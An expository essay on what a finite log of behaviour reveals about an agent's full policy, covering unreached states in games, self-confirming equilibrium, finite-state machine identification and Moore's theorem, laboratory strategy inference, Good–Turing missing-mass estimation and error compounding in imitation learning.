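But game theorists can't drop them. To judge whether the baker would be acting sensibly if the woman did come past, they need to know what the baker expects her to do. This is why Rubinstein reads this part of her strategy as the baker's belief about her.

This interpretation has awkward consequences. Theorists often assume that a player's responses don't depend on the history of the game. If strategies include other people's beliefs, then those beliefs can't change with experience either, although sequential games are meant in large part to model changing beliefs. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen add that a strategy has only one entry for each situation, so all the opponents would have to hold the same belief about what the player would do there.

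In *Rational play in games*, Bonanno (2021) proposes leaving these entries out. His models specify only the moves that players actually make and the beliefs they hold when they make them. A player making a choice has a belief about what would follow each of her options, but the models don't specify whether her beliefs about the options she rejects are true. Bonanno also assesses her rationality only at positions she reaches.

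This is often enough for predicting play. Bonanno (2018) studies games in which players see all earlier moves in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, starting with games in which nobody moves more than once. If everyone who moves in such a game is rational, has no false beliefs and is certain what would follow each option, the play is one that a Nash equilibrium could produce, meaning a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Every play that a Nash equilibrium could produce can also arise under these conditions, so he recovers all the Nash outcomes without saying what anyone would do at an unreached position.

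He also uses an example from Perea to show how hard it can be to fill in the missing entries. Player 1 can end the game at once and receive 3. Otherwise both players move at the same time, with player 1 choosing c or d and player 2 choosing e, f or g. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| d | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

Player 2 will never choose g, because e and f are both better for her whatever player 1 does. Player 1 therefore can't get more than 2 by continuing, and should end the game for a certain 3. If he continued anyway, player 2's choice would depend on how she reasoned. If she looked only at the choices still to come, she would expect c, which is better for him than d once g is ruled out, and would answer with e. If she considered why he gave up the 3, the only explanation would be that he hoped for the 4,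 which requires d, and she would answer with f, her best reply to d. Player 1 ends the game under both lines of reasoning, so they differ only in what player 2 would do at a choice she never reaches.

Bonanno asks whether we need an answer at all. Predicting what rational players will do may not require one, but knowing how an agent would behave in an unvisited state does. In this example, even complete knowledge of the payoffs doesn't provide it.

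### Three ways to face an unreachable state

On the standard philosophical account, which Bonanno takes from Stalnaker and Lewis, "if the agent were in room 6, it would take a" is true if the agent takes a in the most similar world where it is in room 6. It is hard to decide which world is most similar, because someone could place the agent in the room, the agent could get there through its own error, or a programmer could run its program on the input "room 6" without moving it.

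These can give different answers. Suppose the agent is a robot that normally looks up its action in a table by room number, and the entry for room 6 is a. Two safety routines override the table. If the robot has changed rooms without its wheels turning, it takes b. If its wheels have turned but it is in a room that its last intended action could not lead to, it takes c.

| How the robot comes to face room 6 | Action |
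|---|---|
| Someone carries it there | b |
| It intends a in room 1, but a motor fault makes it carry out b | c |
| A programmer looks up room 6 in its table | a |

Neither routine took effect during the log, so the robot's action seemed to depend only on the room. If it did, all three answers would be the same. They differ because "room 6" leaves out how the robot got there. The programmer could add the wheel and motor readings to the input, but choosing which readings to use would again mean deciding how the robot got there.

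Osborne's suggestion that unused entries are plans for mistakes applies to states reached by error. It works best if the mistake is an isolated slip, after which the player thinks as clearly as before. But if the robot took b in room 1 because of a broken sensor, the sensor will still be broken in room 6. Player 2 in Perea's game has a similar problem, because her answer depends on whether she ignores player 1's unexpected move, as she might ignore a slip, or treats it as deliberate.

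A person may have no policy for an unvisited state, because they may never have imagined it. Foo and Schipper study games in which players can be unaware of some possible actions. Such a player may be able to form only a partial strategy at the start, which she adds to when she discovers new possibilities during play.

### How unreachable entries can still matter

Whether a state can be reached depends on the map. Suppose a builder swaps two doors, so that action a in room 1 now leads to room 6 and action b leads to room 2. If the agent keeps the same table, it will go back and forth between rooms 1 and 6. It can no longer reach room 5, because it never gets to room 4. The nine policies again form three groups of three, but this time the groups differ in the action they take in room 6.

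This assumes that the agent doesn't respond to the change itself. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give an example in which it does. A peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth one unit to him, or plant it and harvest four. A dictator has committed to taking all four units if there is a war, which has a probability of one half, and one unit otherwise. The peasant keeps 1.5 units on average if he plants, so he plants.

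After some generations, an economist finds from the records that the low tax brings in one unit and the high tax four, and recommends the high tax every year. When the peasant learns of this, he eats the seed, and the dictator gets nothing. The economist had recorded the tax rate as the state, but the peasant was responding to the rule that set it, and the records covered only one rule. This is a version of the Lucas critique. The new policy at least exposes the error, because it produces the missing observation.

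Other errors last longer because they prevent the observations that would correct them. *Self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) proposed an equilibrium concept that allows for such errors. In a Nash equilibrium, every player responds as well as possible to her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are right. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the beliefs need to be right only about the situations that actually occur. If the players repeat the game, none of them ever sees anything that contradicts her beliefs.

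Bonanno retells one of their examples. Players 1 and 2 can each continue or drop out, and player 2 gets to choose only if player 1 continues. If both continue, each receives 1. If either drops out, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which one did. L gives 3 to player 2 if she dropped out, R gives 3 to player 1 if he did, and otherwise players 1 and 2 get nothing. Player 1 believes that player 3 would choose L, and player 2 believes that player 3 would choose R, so both continue.

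They can't both be right. If player 3 would choose R with probability r, player 1 could expect 3r from dropping out and player 2 could expect 3(1 − r). These add up to 3, so at least one of the two players could expect 1.5 or more, compared with the 1 they get now. No Nash equilibrium therefore produces the same play. Yet a log of the game would show both players continuing for ever, with no entry for player 3. Bonanno reports from Greenberg that, because player 3 does best when the others continue, she would refuse to answer if asked what she would do.

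Player 3's position differs from room 6 because the other players' choices prevent it from arising, so L and R are not equivalent strategies. The procedure will list player 3's position as reachable unless the observer also holds the other players' actions fixed.

Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 paper shows how this could affect economic policy. Two countries each decide whether to offer foreign investors a monopoly, and a multinational company then decides where to invest. Each unit of investment creates total welfare of 3 under a monopoly and 4 under competition. Occasionally one country refuses to offer a monopoly, and the company then invests everything in the other. An international agency studies the records, sees that a country without a monopoly gets no investment, and has both countries grant one. If neither country granted a monopoly, the company would still invest, and both countries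 would be better off. But the two never refuse at the same time, so the records don't show this.

The agency could work it out if it knew the company's payoffs, because investing under competition still earns the company more than not investing. But self-confirming equilibrium requires only that players' beliefs match what they observe (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015). Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) developed a stricter version in which players also use information about their opponents' payoffs.

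Players can also correct a false belief by trying something new. According to Fudenberg and Levine, patient players will experiment enough to correct false beliefs about situations one step away from normal play, but those about situations two or more steps away can persist even among very patient players.

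## When the agent has memory

The agent in the six rooms took action a on both of its visits to room 1. If it has memory, it may still do something else on its next visit, because it has now been in room 4. A policy that takes b in room 1 after a visit to room 4, and a otherwise, fits the log perfectly.

This also makes room 6 reachable, which it was not under any of the nine memoryless policies. Under the policy with memory, the agent will go there the next time it returns to room 1. If the agent may have any amount of memory, the observer has to consider all three actions from room 1, and the agent could still reach any of the six rooms.

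If an agent can remember its entire history, no finite log determines what it will do next. But real agents have limited memory, so a log can still determine part of their policy.

### Finite-state machines

A lamp with a pull cord has a very small memory. The same pull turns it on or off, depending on whether it was already on. *Experiments with Finite State Machines* (Saranakomana, 1975) uses an example like this to explain why a device's output can depend on an internal condition as well as its input.

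A finite-state machine has a limited number of such internal conditions, which we'll call memory states to distinguish them from the situations that the agent faces. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a machine that plays for one of the players consists of:

- a finite set of memory states
- a starting memory state
- an action, cooperate or defect, for each memory state
- a transition rule, which gives the next memory state for each combination of the present one and the other player's move.

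Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, needs two memory states. It cooperates in the first and defects in the second. It starts in the first state, moves to the second when the other player defects, and returns when the other player cooperates.

The transition rule doesn't have to include the machine's own moves, because the machine's memory state already determines them. This no longer holds if the machine can choose its moves at random.

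### The 24 machines that fit five rounds of cooperation

There are 64 machines with two memory states, 1 and 2, that start in state 1. There are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to assign actions to the two states. The transition rule has four entries, one for each combination of state and move by the other player. Each entry is one of the two states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and 4 × 16 = 64 machines.

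In our log, both players cooperated in all five rounds. We find which machines fit the log by running each one against a player who always cooperates.

1. In round 1 the machine is in state 1, so state 1 must cooperate. This leaves 32 machines.
2. After the other player cooperates, 16 of these stay in state 1 and cooperate again in round 2. The other 16 move to state 2. It cooperates in eight of them and defects in the other eight, which no longer fit. This leaves 24.
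3. Rounds 3 to 5 remove nothing. A machine that stayed in state 1 will go on staying there for as long as the other player cooperates, and a machine that moved to state 2 cooperates in both states.

A hundred more rounds of mutual cooperation would leave the same 24 machines.

Many of these machines play the same strategy. In 16 of them both states cooperate, so the moves between them make no difference. In another four, state 2 defects but the machine never leaves state 1. All 20 therefore cooperate whatever the other player does. The last four stay in state 1 while the other player cooperates, and move to state 2 and defect when the other player defects. They differ in what, if anything, makes them cooperate again.

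| Strategy | Machines | After a defection | After a defection, then cooperation | After two defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Grim trigger | 1 | defects | defects | defects |
| One-round punishment | 1 | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Resumes after a further defection | 1 | defects | defects | cooperates |

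Grim trigger never cooperates again. One-round punishment defects once and then returns to cooperation, whatever the other player did in the meantime. The last strategy keeps punishing a player who has gone back to cooperating, and stops only when that player defects again. It is a strange strategy, but it fits the log as well as the others do.

With larger machines, it is harder to see which ones play the same strategy. Saranakomana describes a standard procedure for simplifying them. Two memory states are equivalent if the machine would produce the same outputs from either of them, whatever inputs followed. To find equivalent states, we first group the states by output. We then split any group whose states move to different groups on the same input, and repeat this until no more groups need splitting. Each remaining group can become a single state. In one of her examples, this reduces a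 machine from nine states to five. We should also delete any states that the machine can't reach from its starting state.

After this, the 64 machines reduce to 26 distinct strategies. Twenty machines always cooperate, 20 always defect, and the other 24 each play a different strategy.

### Counting machines or counting strategies

Suppose we want to know whether the player would retaliate if the other player defected in round 6. Four of the 24 machines that fit the log would retaliate (17%), as would four of the five strategies that fit (80%). A Bayesian who started with equal weights on all 64 machines would think retaliation unlikely, while one who started with equal weights on all 26 strategies would expect it. Both have read the same log and agree about which strategies are possible. They disagree only because 20 of the 24 machines are different ways to build the same strategy, which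 is to always cooperate.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't help distinguish the strategies. Suppose that in each round the player has a 0.85 probability of taking the action the strategy prescribes, and otherwise takes the opposite action. All five strategies prescribe cooperation in all five rounds, so the player's moves have probability 0.85^5, or 0.44, under each of them.

### Why we can't fill in the entries separately

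With a memoryless policy, we could fill in each row of the table without looking at the others, but we can't do this for machines. In tit-for-tat, state 2 defects. In another machine that fits the log, the other player's cooperation moves the machine from state 1 to state 2, where it also cooperates. If we take the action in state 2 from tit-for-tat and everything else from the second machine, the result defects in round 2, which contradicts the log. A machine that fits the log can defect in state 2 or move from state 1 to state 2 when the other player cooperates, but it can't do both.

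The same conclusion follows from the count of 24, which is not a power of two. A two-state machine has six entries with two options each, so if the log had fixed some entries and left the rest free, the number of machines that fit would be a power of two.

The observer can't see the memory states. A log of the six rooms shows when the agent returned to room 1, but a log of the game doesn't show whether the player was in the same memory state in rounds 1 and 2. Any conclusion about one entry therefore depends on guesses about the others.

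### Moore's theorem

So far we have limited the player to two memory states. Without a limit, no log can determine the strategy, even if the observer chooses all of the other player's moves.

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, Edward Moore (1956) considered experiments that consist of feeding inputs to a machine and recording its outputs. He proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results in that experiment but would produce different outputs for some other sequence of inputs. The theorem also covers experiments on several copies of the machine that all begin in the same state.

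We can prove it by adding memory states. Suppose the original machine has n states and the longest run in the experiment lasts k rounds.

1. Make k copies of the original machine, one for each round.
2. Change the transitions so that every move leads to the corresponding state in the next copy. The new machine is then in the first copy in round 1, the second copy in round 2, and so on. It does exactly what the original would do, whatever the inputs.
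3. Add one more copy, in which every state has a different action from the one it had in the original. The new machine enters this copy in round k + 1 and stays there.

The new machine has n(k + 1) states. It matches the original for k rounds and then differs in the next. For a player who always cooperates, n = 1, and our five-round log gives k = 5, so the new machine has six states. It cooperates five times whatever happens and then defects for ever.

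The machine can fit any log because the construction gives it a clock. If the experiment runs for a million rounds, the clock only has to count to a million.

### What a limit on memory states adds

The theorem doesn't apply if we know a limit on how many memory states the machine has, because the new machine in the proof may exceed that limit. How much we can infer from the five rounds of cooperation then depends on the limit.

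| Memory states | Machines | Machines that fit | Strategies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 24 | 5 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 1,782 | 186 |

If the player has only one memory state, the log proves that it always cooperates. With three states, 186 strategies fit the log, including one that forgives the first defection and punishes the second.

Some conclusions still hold under a looser limit. If the machine has at most five memory states, five rounds of mutual cooperation guarantee that it will keep cooperating for as long as the other player does. Either it was in the same state in two of those rounds and is repeating a loop of states in which it cooperates, or it was in five different states, which are all the states it has, and it cooperates in each of them. With six states there is no such guarantee, because the machine that defects from round 6 becomes possible.

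Limiting the number of states also limits how long two strategies can look alike. Saranakomana proves that if two states of an N-state machine are distinguishable at all, some sequence of at most N − 1 inputs will distinguish them. We can treat two two-state machines as one four-state machine, so if they play different strategies, they will act differently within three rounds against some sequence of moves. Seven facts are therefore enough to identify a two-state strategy: the player's opening move, its reply to each of the other player's two possible first moves, and its reply to each of the four possible pairs of moves. Our log contains three of these (the opening move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to two rounds of cooperation). The other four all involve a defection, so more rounds of cooperation would not reveal them.

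The limit on the number of memory states can't come from the log, because Moore's construction always provides a larger machine that fits. If the player is deterministic, a log can show only that the player needs at least a certain number of states. Suppose the player cooperates in the first two rounds and defects in the third, while the other player cooperates throughout. No two-state machine can do this, so the player must have at least three states, but it could have thirty.

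An engineer may know the limit on the number of states from the hardware, but such limits are usually much too high to help. A device with one kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 different states, far more than enough to count the rounds of any log anyone will ever collect.

### The difficulty of finding a small machine

We could check all 64 machines with two memory states, but there are about 10^23 machines with ten states, so the observer needs a better method than trying them all.

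We can easily find a machine that fits the log by giving it a new memory state for every round. Finding a small one is much harder. In *Complexity of Automaton Identification from Given Data*, Mark Gold (1978) proved that deciding whether any machine with at most a given number of states fits a given set of data is NP-complete. We can quickly check whether a proposed machine fits, but nobody knows a method that always answers Gold's question in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Finding the smallest machine that fits is at least as hard, because knowing its size would answer Gold's question for any limit on the number of states.

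In a long log where the player sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, the difficulty comes from having to decide in which rounds the player was in the same memory state. Suppose the observer guesses that rounds 3 and 7 share a state. If the other player made the same move in both, rounds 4 and 8 must also share a state, and perhaps rounds 5 and 9 too. The guess may lead to a contradiction many rounds later, and the observer then has to go back and try another.

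Gold's theorem is about the worst case, and many sets of data are easier. It also concerns how hard it is to find a small machine, not whether a small machine is more likely to be the right one. In practice, researchers usually use methods that search likely machines without checking them all.

### Inferring people's strategies from their play

Economists face all these problems when they try to work out what strategies people use in laboratory games. They could ask people to write down a complete strategy, but usually they have only a record of the moves.

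In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004) had 44 students in Montreal play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earned 90 if both cooperated and 60 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 180 and the other earned nothing. After each round the game continued with probability 0.8, so games lasted five rounds on average. Each student played 20 games, each against a new randomly chosen opponent, and made about 100 decisions. The published analysis uses only the first session, which had eight students.

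In their model, each memory state has a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed action. The next memory state depends on both players' moves, since the machine's own move is no longer certain in advance. The model allows 240 transition rules for two memory states, excluding unreachable states and relabelled copies. For three, the paper's formula gives 243,000, although the figure in its text is 343,000.

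The researchers assumed that each student used one machine for all 20 games, and that the students used one, two or three different machines between them. Their prior gave these three possibilities equal weight. It also gave equal weight to machines with one, two and three memory states, and to all transition rules with the same number of memory states. The prior favoured cooperation probabilities close to zero or one in each memory state.

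The detailed results are for the case in which the students used two machines. Five students probably used the first, which has three memory states. It starts in a cautious state, where it cooperates 42% of the time. If the other player cooperates, it moves to a state where it cooperates 95% of the time, and if the other player defects, it moves to one where it cooperates 3% of the time. In the most probable version of this machine, a single unexpected move by the other player then returns it to the cautious state. The other three students probably used a machine that resembles tit-for-tat but starts by defecting.

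### What the data showed and what the model assumed

The data strongly supported some of these conclusions. The posterior probability that all eight students used the same machine was 0.00 to two decimal places, as was the probability that either of the two machines had only one memory state. Within this model, the students differed from each other and their choices depended on what had happened earlier.

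It is less clear that the first machine has three memory states. The analysis gives three states a probability of 1.000, but three was the largest number the model allowed. The data are strong evidence against one or two states, but they can't show that three are better than four.

The number of different machines is also uncertain. For the students, the posterior probability was 0.28 for two machines and 0.72 for three, which is about what we'd expect if they had used only two. When the researchers tried their method on eight simulated players who used exactly two machines, it gave 0.23 for two and 0.77 for three.

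Even within the first machine, the data did not settle the whole transition rule. Nine versions of the rule had almost the same posterior probability, between 0.056 and 0.060 each. They agree on ten of the twelve entries and differ on the next memory state in two cases: when both players cooperate while the machine is in its defecting state, and when both defect while it is in its cooperating state. Both cases require a move that the machine rarely makes in that state, so the data contained very few examples of them. Each entry has three options, which gives nine versions, and their posterior probabilities are almost equal because the prior gave them equal probability. The nine policies in the six rooms were tied in nearly the same way.

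The method worked well when the play was varied enough. Half the simulated players used grim trigger and half used tit-for-tat, and all took the prescribed action 85% of the time. With the number of machines set to two, the analysis gave each correct transition rule a probability of 0.89. But the simulated opponents cooperated or defected at random, so the players had many defections to respond to. If the opponents had always cooperated, no method could have distinguished grim trigger from tit-for-tat.

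Engle-Warnick and colleagues also conclude that the students' strategies did not punish defection harshly enough to support cooperation in equilibrium. The model's limit of three memory states could have affected this conclusion. With these payoffs, a player gains 90 by defecting once against a cooperator and loses 30 in each later round of mutual defection. If players discount later rounds by the 0.8 chance that play continues after each round, a punishment has to last at least seven rounds to outweigh the gain. A deterministic machine needs seven punishing states to count seven rounds, but the model allowed only three states in total. The analysis could have detected a punishment that lasts forever, which needs only one such state, but not one that lasts exactly seven rounds.

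The evidence for punishment was stronger in repeated trust games, in which one player decides whether to trust another with money and the second decides whether to repay that trust. In *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006) compared two settings of this game for which theory makes different predictions. In one setting, almost all the strategies they inferred were consistent with equilibrium, including triggers that punish a player who fails to cooperate. Across both settings, nearly every inferred strategy was a best response to at least one of those inferred for the other players. This second result is weaker than it may sound, because a strategy counts even if it is a best response to only one opposing strategy that is rare in practice.

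### How much tit-for-tat do people play?

An analysis can avoid an arbitrary limit by allowing machines of any size. *Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in repeated games* (Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou, 2018) uses a prior that does this but favours machines with few memory states. Under this prior, a machine is more likely to move to a memory state it has already used often than to a new one. With more data, the analysis can move towards larger machines if the smaller ones fit badly.

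They applied it to prisoner's dilemma experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette published in 2011. The original analysis compared a short list of strategies chosen in advance, and attributed more than 80% of play to tit-for-tat and always defecting. In 2015, Breitmoser argued that semi-grim explains the data better, a strategy the original analysis couldn't have found because it wasn't on the list. In the version that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe, a cooperating player starts defecting with probability 0.6 after the other player defects. It then returns to cooperating with probability 0.4 after each round in which the other player cooperates.

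Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues analysed 41 pairs who had played at least ten rounds together. When the payoff for mutual cooperation was low, always defecting was the most common inferred strategy. As the payoff rose, always cooperating became more common. They found relatively little tit-for-tat.

These people might still have retaliated. Many of the pairs either cooperated in every round or defected in every round. As the paper acknowledges, such play is consistent with tit-for-tat, but a simpler strategy predicts it just as well, and the prior favours the simpler one. Our five rounds of cooperation are a log of this kind. One analysis of these experiments found a lot of tit-for-tat and another found little, at least partly because they allowed different machines and weighted them differently.

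The researchers also examined one pair who played 23 rounds, chosen because their pattern of play seemed complex. They found some evidence of tit-for-tat and semi-grim, but most of the probability went to machines with three or more memory states. They suggest that people's real strategies are more complex than current theory predicts.

Their own simulations give a reason to doubt this. They simulated 200 games of four known strategies against a random opponent, and in some tests they corrupted 20% of the observations. The machines inferred from corrupted data had more memory states than the true ones, because the analysis mistook some of the noise for memory. Even without noise, it tended to infer too many states from a moderate amount of data, and found the right number only with more. Twenty-three rounds between two people who sometimes make mistakes could easily produce the same effect.

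In the same simulations, the analysis often predicted the player's next move correctly before it identified the right machine. When the record is short, many machines fit it, and they can all produce the same next move. For example, our five strategies all cooperate in round 6. An observer who relied on any one of them could keep predicting correctly for years, and would find out whether it was the right one only after the other player defected.

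## How often unseen states arise and what they can cost

An observer who does not know most of an agent's policy can still predict the agent well for years if the states missing from the log rarely come up. The number of missing states is therefore a poor guide to how much they matter. One log might omit a thousand states that together come up once in a million steps, while another might omit a single state that comes up once in ten steps.

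In the six rooms, only room 5 matters, because a deterministic memoryless agent that fits the log can never enter room 6. Half of the agent's circuits from room 1 go through room 4, and one in ten visits to room 4 leads to room 5, so 5% of circuits include room 5. The average circuit takes 3.05 steps, so in the long run the agent spends 0.05/3.05 = 1.6% of its steps in room 5.

### Missing mass

The missing mass is the probability that the next state drawn is one the log does not contain. It is easiest to analyse when the states are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as Berend and Kontorovich (2011) assume in *The Missing Mass Problem*. If a state has probability p, all N draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, and it then adds p to the missing mass. Adding up over the states gives the average:

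expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^N

Common states contribute little to this sum because the log has almost certainly recorded them, and very rare states contribute little because they hardly ever occur. A state contributes most when p = 1/(N + 1), and its contribution is then just under 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718. With |S| states, the expected missing mass is therefore at most |S|/(eN), whatever their probabilities. For 100 states and 10,000 draws, this bound is 0.37%.

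This bound is hard to improve. Berend and Kontorovich show that if all states but one have probability 1/(N + 1), the expected missing mass is at least 8(|S| − 1)/(27N), which is about 80% of the bound when there are many states.

These are averages over all the logs that could have occurred, so the missing mass for a particular log may be higher. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass exceeds its average by less than 3√|S| ln(1/δ)/N. In the example with 100 states, the missing mass is below 1.3% with probability at least 95%.

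The bound also applies only when the number of states is finite. With infinitely many states, the expected missing mass still falls towards zero, but Berend and Kontorovich prove that it can fall arbitrarily slowly. This is a problem for an observer who describes each situation in great detail, because every extra detail multiplies the number of states.

### The Good–Turing estimate

An observer who knows neither the probabilities nor the number of states can still estimate the missing mass from the log. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of draws whose state occurs exactly once. Alan Turing developed the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

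*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why the Good–Turing estimate works. If we remove one draw from the log, it is as good as a fresh one, and its state is new to the remaining draws only if it occurred once in the full log. The estimate is the fraction of draws whose state is new in this sense. Its average over many logs is exactly the expected missing mass after N − 1 draws, so it is slightly too high for N.

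*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/N, which means a typical error of 0.08 with 100 draws and 0.008 with 10,000. No method can get the worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/N, so room for improvement is limited.

An absolute error this small can still be a large relative error. If the true missing mass is one in a million, an estimate of one in a thousand is off by less than 0.001 but is a thousand times too high. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator is reliable in this relative sense, even with unlimited data. An observer worried about a rare disaster needs to know whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a million, and may not be able to tell from the log.

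### What the estimate gives for the six rooms

Rooms 3 and 4 each occur once in the six-room log, so the Good–Turing estimate is 2/6, or 33%. The true long-run figure is 1.6%, about twenty times lower. (The log also omits two rooms, but that is a coincidence, because the estimate counts rooms 3 and 4 and not rooms 5 and 6.)

The estimate is unreliable partly because the log has only six steps and those steps depend on each other. The agent passes through rooms 1 and 2 on every circuit, so those four entries give no information about how many rare rooms there are. Only the two moves out of room 2 were random, and they led to different rooms, which happens half the time. If both had led to room 3, the estimate would have been zero, even though the agent spends 18% of its steps in rooms 4 and 5. With a log this short, the estimate can be much too low or much too high.

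A longer log would help, but slowly. A log of 20 circuits, or about 61 steps, has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of missing room 5. The observer needs 59 circuits, or about 180 steps, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Why one long trajectory is harder

With independent draws, the next state has the same distribution as every later one, but on a trajectory it depends on where the agent is. The six-room log ends with action c in room 4, so the probability that the next state is new is 10%. If the agent is in room 1, the probability is zero, because it will go to room 2. The 1.6% figure is a long-run probability, the kind of probability that Pananjady and colleagues set out to estimate.

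Good–Turing can fail badly when each state depends on the one before, even if the log is long. For example, an agent in a building with 10,000 rooms might stay where it is with probability 95% at each step and otherwise move to a room picked at random. After 1,000 steps it has seen about 50 rooms, so 99.5% of the building is missing from the log. Good–Turing estimates this share from the number of rooms that occur exactly once in the log. Few do, because the agent rarely leaves a room one step after entering it, so the estimate is only about 0.3%. A longer log doesn't fix this if the number of rooms grows too and stays much larger than the number of steps.

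Their remedy is an estimator that decides whether an entry's state is new by comparing it only with entries outside a window around it. The window has to be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the agent's starting point stops affecting where it is likely to be. The mean squared error is then of the order of the mixing time divided by the length of the log, up to a logarithmic factor, however many states there are, and no method can do much better in the worst case.

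The six-room log is shorter than the agent's mixing time. An agent that starts in room 1 has an 86% chance (0.95³) of being back there nine steps later, although in the long run it spends only 33% of its steps there. Using a window can't correct the estimate, because ignoring neighbouring entries can only make more entries look new, which would leave the estimate at 33% or raise it.

Pananjady and colleagues also extend their estimator to states that appear only a few times in the log. The observer can then estimate how often the agent will face a state with, say, fewer than ten recorded visits. This is useful if the agent may randomise, because the observer can then learn little about its action probabilities from a single visit.

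All of this assumes that the agent can always return to any state it has left. Suppose that before the log began, the agent entered one of two buildings at random and the door locked behind it. After a thousand circuits, the observer will have seen every room in that building many times, and the estimated missing mass will be close to zero. That estimate is correct for the rest of the run. For predicting new runs, however, the log is only a single sample, because it has no entries for the other building, which the agent would enter half the time.

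### The cost of copying the log and guessing elsewhere

Separate runs remove this difficulty, because the states the agent occupies at any given step are then independent draws, one from each run. Rajaraman and colleagues use such data to measure how much reward a learner can lose by not knowing what an expert does in unseen states. The expert performs N runs of H steps each and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The learner copies the expert wherever the log records the expert's action, and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. Its loss is the expert's expected total reward minus its own.

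Their policies may use a different rule at each step, so each open entry is a state and time step pair. The following argument is for a deterministic expert.

1. At any one step, the N runs supply N draws of the state, so the expected missing mass is of order |S|/N.
2. Over H steps, the probability of meeting at least one unseen entry is at most of order |S|H/N.
3. Until that happens, the learner does exactly what the expert would do. Afterwards it can lose at most one unit of reward per step, so at most H in total.

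The expected loss is therefore at most of order |S|H²/N. The horizon H is squared because a longer run gives the learner more chances to make a mistake and more reward to lose after one. Researchers call this error compounding.

The harm from a wrong guess depends on the environment. In the six rooms, every action in room 5 leads back to room 1, so a learner that guesses wrongly there can lose only one step's reward. Suppose instead that action b in room 5 locked the agent in permanently, and that the expert never took it. Room 5 would still account for only 1.6% of the expert's steps. But a learner that picked one of the three actions at random on each visit would have a 0.05 × 1/3 = 1/60 chance of being locked in per circuit, and an 81% chance within 100 circuits.

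### Why no learner can always do better

Even a cleverer learner can't avoid this loss in general. Rajaraman and colleagues show this by constructing an environment where, in every ordinary state, the expert's action earns a reward and the next state is drawn afresh at random. Any other action sends the agent to a bad state, where it stays without reward until the run ends. Most of the states have probability 1/(N + 1), the value that makes the missing mass largest. For any rule the learner uses for unseen entries, there is an expert whose actions it guesses wrongly often enough to lose an amount of order |S|H²/N (or of order H, if that is smaller).

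The same limit holds if the learner, instead of having a log, performs N runs itself and asks what the expert would do in each state it reaches. As soon as it departs from the expert's action, it lands in the bad state and learns nothing more in that run. It therefore learns most by following the expert's answers, which gives it the same data as N expert runs. Asking can help in environments where mistakes are easier to recover from.

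### Choosing among the consistent policies with a map

Knowing where actions lead can also reduce the loss. Rajaraman and colleagues propose a four-step algorithm, MIMIC-MD, for a learner that knows the transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states.

1. Divide the recorded runs at random into two halves.
2. Consider only policies that copy the expert on every entry in the first half.
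3. In the second half, find the runs that pass through an entry missing from the first half, and count how often each state-action pair occurs at each step from then on.
4. Use the known transitions to calculate the same frequencies for each policy under consideration, and choose the policy that comes closest to the counts.

Suppose the expert is driving a car, and the first half of the log contains no example of a certain junction. A few runs in the second half pass through it, and nearly all of them are on the main road ten steps later. A policy that turns into a field at the junction and stays there matches those runs badly, but one that drives straight back to the road matches them much better. The learner can tell these policies apart only because it knows where each action leads.

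The algorithm compares frequencies only for runs that have already met an unfamiliar entry. In all other runs, the learner and the expert behave identically, so including them would add sampling noise without helping the learner choose. The expected loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N, or H√(|S|/N) if that is smaller. Rajaraman and colleagues also give a guarantee for when the transitions are known only approximately, with an additional loss that depends on the approximation error.

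MIMIC-MD chooses actions that take the learner to roughly the same states as the expert. Different actions can lead to the same states, so this is enough to match the expert's reward but gives much less information about what the expert would do in an unseen state. The chosen policy may even contradict some entries in the second half of the log, because the algorithm matches their overall frequencies rather than each individual entry.

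For 100 states, runs of 50 steps and 10,000 recorded runs, the loss without a map is of order 100 × 50²/10,000 = 25, which is half of the largest possible total reward. With a map it is of order 100 × 50^1.5/10,000, or about 3.5. Both figures ignore constants, so they show how the loss grows with the horizon better than they predict its size. (Using the missing-mass bound with its factor of 1/e, we get at most about 9 for the first.)

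### Why the map doesn't remove the problem

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that MIMIC-MD has an efficient implementation and that no algorithm can improve on H^(3/2) when there are at least three states.

Their main example has four states. The agent waits in the first, and at each step it has a probability of 1/N of moving to a junction. There it chooses between a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step and a state that gives none, and it stays in whichever it chose. The expert's choice at the junction can be different at every time step. In N runs, there is on average about one visit to the junction at each time step, so for roughly 37% of the steps the log contains no visit.

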